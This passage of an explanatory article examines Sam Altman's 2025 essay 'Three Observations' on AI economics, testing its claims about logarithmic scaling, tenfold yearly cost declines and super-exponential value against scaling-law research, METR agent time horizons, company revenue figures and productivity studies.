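# Sam Altman's essay "Three Observations" on the economics of AI

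## What Altman argued in "Three Observations"

*Three Observations* is a short essay on the economics of AI by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Altman published it on his personal blog on 9 February 2025. He claims that the intelligence of an AI model grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, that a given level of intelligence becomes about ten times cheaper to use every year, and that the value of added intelligence rises faster than exponentially. He concludes that investors have no reason to stop increasing their spending on AI, then discusses how cheap intelligence might affect work and the distribution of wealth.

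The argument bore directly on OpenAI's business. On 21 January 2025, the company and its partners, including SoftBank and Oracle, had announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years. A day earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a freely downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a small fraction of the price. Some investors now doubted that AI needed so much hardware, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value. In a Reddit Q&A, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about withholding its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The essay came out just before the AI Action Summit in Paris, where, as BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025) noted, world leaders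 and technology executives were discussing regulation.

It is unclear whether Altman was writing for himself or for OpenAI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, took the essay for a personal post that "sort of reads like an official OpenAI blog post". Altman opens with OpenAI's mission statement, writes "we" nearly throughout, and thanks three OpenAI colleagues, Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry, for reviewing drafts. But he gave it none of the special presentation he had given "The Intelligence Age", a similar essay from September 2024.

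In a footnote, Altman says he does not intend to reinterpret OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, then its largest investor, and that he fully expects the partnership to last. OpenAI's mission statement refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the contract excluded from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. An announcement by OpenAI's chief executive that AGI was coming into view could therefore seem like a commercial move. The footnote suggests that Altman expected people to read the post as company policy.

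Altman defines AGI loosely. He calls it "a weakly defined term" but says it generally means a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. OpenAI's 2018 charter set a higher bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman's 2025 definition does not require a system to be autonomous or to outperform humans, and "increasingly complex" does not specify when a system qualifies. People still disagree about whether one has. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the newsletter Latent Space summed up the view of Greg Brockman, the company's president, as "AGI is here". *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a few weeks before the end of that year Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, preferred "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" for Claude Fable 5.2, a model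 from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

### Scaling, price and value

Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources he counts are training compute, inference compute and data. Training compute is the computation developers use once to build a language model, adjusting billions of numbers until the program becomes good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Inference compute is the computation used each time the model is run afterwards. With more of it, a model can often solve a harder problem, for instance by working through a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

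The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power of ten that gives that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 1,000,000 is 6. A quantity proportional to the logarithm of spending therefore rises by the same amount each time spending increases tenfold. If $1 million buys 6 units of intelligence, $10 million buys 7 and $100 million buys 8. The seventh unit costs an extra $9 million, and the eighth an extra $90 million. A developer who wants to add one unit every year has to spend ten times as much each year as the year before.

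Altman's evidence is the scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. He writes that they are accurate over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and that a developer can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". The units in the example are notional because the formulas predict error at a task such as guessing text, and Altman moves from there to intelligence without a separate argument.

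Altman claims that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that people use much more of it as a result. His example is the price per token of OpenAI's own models, which he says fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. He compares the fall in cost with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. At that rate the number of transistors grows fourfold in three years, while a tenfold yearly fall in cost would reduce the price of a $1,000 job to $1 over the same period.

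The essay's argument depends most on the remaining claim, which is also the one it supports least. Altman writes that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature" but offers no data. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor at each equal step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. In super-exponential growth the factor itself increases, as in 1, 2, 8, 64, where the quantity is multiplied by two, then four, then eight.

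### How the claims work together

Logarithmic returns alone would be bad for an investor, who pays ten times more for each equal step. The investment is worthwhile because of how the value grows with each step, so it matters a lot that Altman wrote "super-exponential" rather than "exponential". The invented values below show why.

| Spending | Units of intelligence | Value, if every step multiplies it by 5 | Value, if the steps multiply it by 5, 10 and 20 |
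|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6 | $2 million | $2 million |
| $10 million | 7 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | 8 | $50 million | $100 million |
| $1 billion | 9 | $250 million | $2 billion |

With a constant factor of five, value grows exponentially, but the investor still ends up losing three dollars in every four because spending grows by a factor of ten. Exponential growth in value would keep up with spending only if its factor were at least ten. If the factor rises, its starting point hardly matters, provided it climbs past ten and stays there. The investor in the last column breaks even twice and then doubles the money. One more step, multiplying value by 40, would turn $10 billion of spending into $80 billion, a gain the investor would miss by stopping early.

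In its strongest form, Altman's argument has three parts. First, scaling laws remove much of the usual risk that money spent on research will produce nothing, because a developer can estimate how much better the next model will be before paying for it. Second, the high price of each new level of ability is temporary. If a new model is ten times more expensive to run, a year of falling prices cancels the increase, and people who could not have afforded the model at its release become customers. Third, small gains in ability can greatly increase its value. A model that does nine tenths of a job still needs a worker for the rest, while a slightly better one that completes the job can run in as many copies as the available chips allow.

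Two later essays by Altman (2025) filled in some of what the February essay had left out. In "The Gentle Singularity", posted in June, he described how AI could speed up the research that produces better AI, and said progress would look very different if ten years of work could be done in one year, or even a month. This is a possible mechanism for each step being worth more than the last. In "Abundant Intelligence", posted in September, he proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He suggested that with 10 gigawatts, AI might find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on Earth, and that a world short of compute would have to choose between them. Neither essay measures the value of a step, so they don't settle the choice between the table's last two columns.

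### What Altman expected to happen

Altman hedges his forecasts in the February essay. His main example is a software engineering agent, an AI system that carries out a task through many steps of its own. It would "eventually" do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks up to a couple of days long. It would need "lots of human supervision and direction", would not have the biggest new ideas, and would be very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. Altman then asks the reader to imagine 1,000 such junior coworkers, or a million, in every field of knowledge work. The example matters because of the number of agents, since one alone would be an unremarkable hire.

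Altman expected little to change in the near term, with people in 2025 mostly spending their time as they had in 2024. That was a safe forecast, and in June he wrote that most people were still not talking to AI all day. For the longer term, he compared AI to the transistor, which spread into nearly every product while its gains went to the public at large. He expected science to speed up a great deal and some industries to change very little. The prices of many goods would fall, while land and luxury goods might become much more expensive. He favored giving individuals more control over the technology, including through more open-source releases, because he saw the other likely path as authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. He also worried that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up", and suggested a "compute budget" for everyone on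 Earth as one remedy.

His expectations for 2035 are much greater. He writes that everyone on Earth will "perhaps" be capable of accomplishing more than the most impactful person of 2025, and that anyone "should" be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everybody alive in 2025. The second claim could be read as a forecast or a goal. He doesn't explain in either claim how to measure it.

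### The agent forecast against the record of 2026

The software agent is easier to check, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured task length since before Altman's agents existed in any useful form. METR has skilled professionals attempt each task and records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve to an agent's results to estimate its chance of success at each task length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. This measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs.

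Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two weeks after Altman's essay, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months over the preceding six years. At that pace, agents would have reached 16 hours, or two working days, in the second half of 2027, but they got there sooner. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) put the doubling time at four months. METR had by then added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,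 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Altman was soon proved right about the length of tasks. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR compares its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. Records from ordinary work show that agents still needed a fair amount of help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported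 that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

The horizon is much shorter when agents must be more reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google at a success rate of 80%. The extrapolation for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). These ratios deserve some caution, because the 26.7 hours was reconstructed from a general capability index, and Naam also takes up the objection that real workloads contain impossible tasks. Still, the short horizon is compatible with OpenAI's 46%. If success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, an agent can finish nearly half of the tasks that take a morning and yet fail one in five of those that take a quarter of an hour. A manager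 would then have to check all of the agent's work, which fits Altman's phrase "lots of human supervision".

Progress has also been uneven, as he predicted. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems, the software that runs finished models. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None, including the two that top Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. After early tests of GPT-6 Astra, over 20 billion tokens of practical work, Latent Space had called it one of a class of "fully capable AI Engineers". The difference between engineering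 and a research group's work may explain part of the gap, but Epoch also judged its results against a fixed standard.

Altman's remark about big ideas holds for work where success takes judgment, but not for work where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train a model on checkable work by rewarding success, and agents have surpassed Altman's junior engineer at it. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. In June, METR (2026) had watched Claude Mythos 5 misread nuanced instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended task, and thought it unlikely that the model could reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) wrote that the model's successor, Mythos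 5.2, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

The number of AI coworkers, which Altman imagined reaching a thousand or a million, is rising fast from a low base. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to a company figure quoted by Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that the industry's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. In July, Altman went beyond his comparison to junior coworkers, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes that claim. eWeek objected to the 3.1 figure on the grounds that OpenAI had not shown that three times the labor yields three times the research.

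## Whether ever larger spending on AI pays off

Altman argues for investment on the grounds that AI's intelligence grows slowly with spending but its value grows very quickly with intelligence. Researchers have measured the relationship between spending and intelligence in detail since 2020. The evidence on value is newer and comes mostly from company accounts and economic statistics published in 2026.

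### The evidence for logarithmic returns

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. With enough data and a model of the best size for the available compute, loss was proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

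Because that exponent is so small, using ten times as much compute cuts the loss by only about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). To halve the loss, a developer has to double the compute 20 times, to about a million times the original amount.

This is strictly a power law, not a logarithm, but with such a small exponent the two are hard to tell apart over a limited range. If a model starts with a loss of 3.00, three successive tenfold increases in compute lower it to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12, in steps of 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, those points lie close to a straight line. The difference is clearer by the sixth tenfold increase, which lowers the loss by only 0.18.

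The trend also can't continue forever. Kaplan and colleagues noted that loss must level off before it reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes a floor in the law, below which no amount of compute can reduce loss. It also treats the law as a local fit whose slope varies between experiments. Altman's remark about spending "arbitrary amounts of money" goes well beyond what these sources support.

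Altman also counted inference compute, which the 2020 law leaves out. The evidence on inference compute includes a chart that OpenAI published in September 2024 for its reasoning model o1. The model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high school students rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of inference compute.

### Ord's and Marcus's objections

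The philosopher Toby Ord took the o1 chart as a bad sign. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), released four weeks before Altman's essay, Ord points out that equal gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute, a pattern computer scientists usually see in brute-force methods such as trying every possible solution in turn. He considers the 2020 law little better, because the compute required grows with the 20th power of accuracy if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss.

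Ord's other example is OpenAI's series of models. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 arithmetic operations to train, GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25, so each generation used about 70 times as much compute as the last. Each was clearly better than its predecessor, but Ord thinks people would expect that from 70 times the resources in any other field. He calls this "poor but predictable scaling". Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but this doesn't change his mind because the compute needed still rises just as steeply as results improve.

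But that factor of three matters a great deal to whoever pays the bill. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, starts from the same kind of power law and asks how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of energy each year. By Lu's formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls 14% in ten years if efficiency doesn't improve, and 31% if efficiency doubles every 16 months, a rate that earlier researchers found for image-recognition algorithms. Ord is right that efficiency doesn't change the exponent, but it greatly increases how far along the curve a developer can get with the same energy.

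Ord also concedes that even if benchmark scores rise slowly with spending, financial returns may rise quickly with those scores. Altman's argument depends on this possibility. If returns grew faster than spending overall, Ord writes, this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. As long as each model earned enough to pay for the next, they could continue until they ran short of power, chips or data.

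Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, made a stronger claim ten days after Altman's post. He wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that "pure scaling has not worked". His main evidence was that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still invented facts, including an earthquake in Montana. He doubted that extra inference compute would make the approach work, because developers were demonstrating it on mathematics and coding, where they could generate large amounts of verified training data. He predicted that many AI companies would never earn back their investments and that a major correction was coming, "possibly soon".

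Progress did not stall, as the rise in METR's time horizons shows. Marcus was more accurate about where the gains would come, since agents have improved most at work that a computer can check. By "pure scaling" he meant adding data and chips in training, but part of the later progress came from reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) and from inference compute. Both are also ways of spending more on compute, so they support Altman's broader claim.

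In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argued in February that the gains from scaling were shrinking in training on text and would soon shrink in reinforcement learning and inference too. He expected scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward. METR's figures for 2026 show an acceleration, but they can't refute a forecast about 2027. Ord had also said that METR's time horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on inference, a cost the horizons don't include.

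### From intelligence to value

Altman's first and third observations can be combined into one formula. Let R be the resources spent and let intelligence be I = log10(R), so that each tenfold increase in spending adds one unit. Suppose first that value grows exponentially with intelligence, as V = 10^(pI), where p is a constant. Since 10^I is simply R, this gives

V = R^p.

The logarithm and the exponential cancel, so value is proportional to spending raised to the power p. If p is 0.7, ten times the spending yields about five times the value, as in the earlier case of a constant factor of five. Returns diminish whenever p is below 1. If p is 1, value grows in proportion to spending, and if p is above 1, each extra dollar adds more value than the one before.

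In a super-exponential relation, the exponent rises with spending. For example, if V = 10^(I²/10), a tenfold increase in spending from I = 4 to I = 5 raises the power of ten from 1.6 to 2.5, which multiplies value by 7.9. Another tenfold increase, to I = 6, raises the power to 3.6 and multiplies value by 12.6. Returns therefore diminish at the first step, because value grows by less than spending, and increase at the second, because it grows by more.

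Altman could also reach his conclusion without super-exponential value. Value also depends on things other than spending, such as cheaper chips, better algorithms and new customers. If a multiplier k represents their effect, then V = kR^p. When p is below 1, profit is greatest at a spending level of R = (pk)^(1/(1−p)). With p at 0.7, doubling k raises that level about tenfold. Steady improvement in technology could therefore justify exponentially increasing investment for years, even with diminishing returns at any given moment, though investment would have to stop growing when k did.

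But intelligence has no natural unit, and Zvi Mowshowitz has remarked that "linear" intelligence is hard to define. In the last example, defining a new scale, J = I²/10, would make value 10^J, an ordinary exponential, without changing anything about the models or their customers. The scaling law has the same ambiguity. For the same models, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller drop in loss than the one before and a larger gain in Ord's measure of accuracy, while the logarithm of the loss falls by the same amount each time. Altman's third observation can't be tested separately from a choice of scale, but evidence can show how value changes with spending.

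### Bottlenecks

One reason to expect a low p comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, whose model a reviewer of Altman's draft has used. Boaz Barak, the reviewer, sets out a simplified version in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. Suppose that AI cannot do a fraction ρ of the tasks in some line of work, and does the rest λ times as productively as a person. If every task is necessary, overall productivity rises by a factor of

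1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ).

When AI can't do a tenth of the tasks and is ten times as productive at the others, the gain is 5.3-fold. Making it a thousand times as productive raises the gain only to 9.9-fold, and no further improvement at those tasks can take it past 10. The limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of tasks AI can't do, because people still have to spend the same time on those tasks. If ρ stays fixed, more spending on the tasks AI already does brings smaller and smaller gains, and p falls toward zero.

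For value to keep rising quickly, AI must take over more of the tasks. Barak uses METR's time horizons to consider how fast this might happen. If the share of tasks longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time, each doubling of the horizon halves the share left to people. With a doubling every six months, AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to doing 97% of them in two years. Barak calls the assumption "very rough" and says it ignores the time businesses take to adopt a technology. Automation has spread much more slowly over the last 80 years. Even this aggressive case does not imply a high p. The limit on productivity would rise fourfold a year, but Barak cites an estimate that training compute has been growing at the same rate, so value would grow roughly in step with compute.

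The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so automating all of it would raise GDP by about 2%. Barak estimates that cognitive labor makes up at least 30%, and automating all of it would raise GDP by a little over 40%. For comparison, he cites forecasts by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the bank Goldman Sachs.

| Forecast or scenario | AI's addition to yearly GDP growth, in percentage points |
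|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast | about 0.1 |
| Full automation of software over a decade | about 0.2 |
| Goldman Sachs's forecast | about 1.5 |
| Full automation of cognitive labor over a decade | about 3.5 |
| Enough growth to double GDP in a decade | about 5 |

The last three rows of the table all describe large changes for the United States, where GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a rate that held through electrification and the arrival of the internet. Barak allows that gains could exceed the cap, because AI that discovers new ideas could also raise productivity in industries it doesn't automate. He also models AI as extra workers. Ten million of them would raise US GDP by about 4%, and doubling the workforce would raise it by about 50%. That calculation holds capital fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the one before.

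### Revenue against compute

OpenAI has published figures that can be used to estimate p. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Capacity grew 9.5-fold over the two years and revenue about tenfold, so p is very close to 1. Friar says that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

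Ord accepts the numbers but doubts the explanation. In his exchange with readers in Tremlett and Ord, he called it a fluke that the exponent stayed so close to 1 while OpenAI changed how it trained and ran its models. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford, or that OpenAI set its prices to make revenue match its investment. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. His objection is strong because models and products improved and the number of customers grew between 2023 and 2025, and two years of totals can't separate the effect of spending (p) from everything else (k).

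Anthropic's accounts look even better for Altman. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the company had less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion in revenue against $5.6 billion in compute costs, or $2.08 for every dollar. This faster growth in revenue also gave Anthropic its first operating profit. Marcus's forecast that many AI companies would fail to recover their investments now looks doubtful for at least one of the largest.

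Anthropic's rapid revenue growth may not last. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue more than doubled from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, but then rose by less than half, to a reported $16.8 billion in the third. Anthropic has also signed $630 billion of compute contracts, of which it can't cancel 70%, so it must pay at least $441 billion, more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Williams concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the company could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation.

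The rest of the industry has made the same bet. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter write in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about 3.6% of US GDP a year. Spending on this scale shows that investors share Altman's expectations, but returns would be stronger evidence that the investment pays off.

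### Output in the wider economy

Altman's claim was about "socioeconomic value", which is broader than revenue. A company can gain revenue by taking customers from a rival, and its customers can gain far more than they pay. If AI were already producing enormous value, that value should eventually show up in productivity, the output from a given amount of work.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November that the data center buildout had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. Companies were by then investing about $840 billion a year in data centers and their equipment. Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy for the estimate. He attributes the small effect mostly to imports, assuming that 75% of the extra investment went to goods made abroad, which add nothing to US GDP.

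These estimates measure the effect of spending the money, and the simulation would give the same result if the data centers stood idle, so they are a poor test of what intelligence is worth. Furman's comment on productivity is more relevant. He thinks AI has begun to raise it slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects on productivity. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Some of the missing value may appear as firms adopt the technology.

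Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because the gains also shrink among people who already use AI heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Use of all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. The effect became smaller at each stage closer to a finished product:

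| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Jones's model predicts this pattern, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero means it can't at all. Barak's version of the model implies a value of 0.5, so the bottleneck in software appears tighter than the one he assumed.

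The tools became more valuable with each generation. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, adding interactive agents brought the increase to 20%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 30%. These steps are roughly equal and show no sign of the acceleration that Altman described, though three points are too few to fit a curve. The study doesn't report what each generation cost to build, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the value.

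Consumers had gained little by the time of the study. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones.

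## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Researchers have reported annual declines from less than twofold to 900-fold, largely because they measured different things. Altman's own example has a similar problem.

### The 150-fold example

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the token price fell by much less than the 150-fold drop that Altman claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and $60 per million tokens of output (the text the model writes). Willison (2024) reports that GPT-4o's prices were $5 and $15 in July 2024, and that OpenAI cut them to $2.50 and $10 in August.

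The figure does fit GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists it at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. Analysts combine the two prices into one average, weighted by typical use. *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* assumes 80% input and 20% output. With that mix, GPT-4o mini was exactly 150 times cheaper than GPT-4.

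| Model and date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Average at 80% input | Fall from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30.00 | $60.00 | $36.00 | |
| GPT-4o, July 2024 | $5.00 | $15.00 | $7.00 | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4.00 | 9-fold |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.24 | 150-fold |

Altman probably had the smaller model in mind. Using it would be fair if it was as capable as GPT-4, and on some tests it was. OpenAI reported that it scored 87% on HumanEval, a coding test, while Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 at 67%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the smaller model scored slightly lower, at 82% against 86%.

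A 150-fold fall in 16 months is 150^(12/16), or about 43-fold a year, which is more than four times the tenfold yearly rate Altman claimed. GPT-4o's ninefold fall in 17 months is about 4.7-fold a year, less than half his rate. Both are well above Moore's law, where a doubling every 18 months is 2^(12/18), or about 1.6-fold a year.

Better support for the tenfold figure comes from a November 2024 analysis by the venture capital firm a16z. It found that GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021, and that three years later the cheapest model that could match its MMLU score cost 6 cents. That is a 1,000-fold fall, or tenfold a year.

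### Three kinds of price

Posted token prices are the easiest measure of cost to look up, but the trend depends heavily on which models a researcher picks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-3's $60 per million input tokens in 2020 with the $1 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, in July 2026. That is a 60-fold fall, or about twofold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) starts from the same $60 but ends with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 10 cents in February 2025, a 600-fold fall in less time. Prices for the most expensive models have fallen far less. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If 80% of the tokens are input, the average is $18 per million, half of what GPT-4 cost at launch.

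Altman's claim is about the price at constant capability, which none of these comparisons measures. To measure it, a researcher chooses a benchmark score and finds the lowest cost of reaching that score with any model available at each date.

The price per task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Suppose one model charges $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 2,000 tokens, while a newer one charges $2 per million but uses 20,000 tokens because it reasons before answering. The newer model's tokens cost a fifth as much, but its answer costs 4 cents instead of 2. In October 2026, the interview show Cheeky Pint titled the last segment of its conversation with Altman, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, "Token pricing is fake". That title is an overstatement because customers do pay by the token, but the amount of work done per token varies.

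### The cheapest way to reach a score

In March 2025, Epoch AI tracked the token price of the cheapest model to reach various scores on six benchmarks over the previous three years. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 12 cents in December 2024, using Microsoft's small Phi 4 model. On Epoch's fitted trend, the price of reaching that score fell 40-fold per year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, and Epoch warned that the fastest trends were less than a year old and might not last.

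Newer models may use more tokens to reach the same score, which token prices alone don't capture. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark, multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. They took old prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Their main estimates include only models that offered a better score or a lower cost than earlier ones, since customers would have little reason to choose the others. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was 4.7 a year, but it came from only 13 data points and its uncertainty range included no fall at all.

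Epoch returned to the question in September 2026 with a study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that also counted tokens. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes it. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest in games, by 7- to 10-fold.

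Roodman and Bye also found that the cost falls more slowly as a capability ages. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold. They suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a new level of performance, and loses that premium as competitors catch up.

In their most striking example, the cost fell much faster than average. A model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

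### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because the work costs less to do or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to separate these causes. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it.

On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score with open models fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 3.2 is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data and designs that use only part of a model for each token. For all models together, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 for competition. In mathematics, the algorithmic factor was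 almost the same, at 3.3, but the competition factor was about 2.5.

If this split is right, most of the fall could continue as long as researchers keep finding better methods, while the part due to competition must end when profit margins run out. The algorithmic estimate depends heavily on which models are included, though. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model instead of only those that improved on earlier ones, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper chips alone.

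### Prices across the whole market

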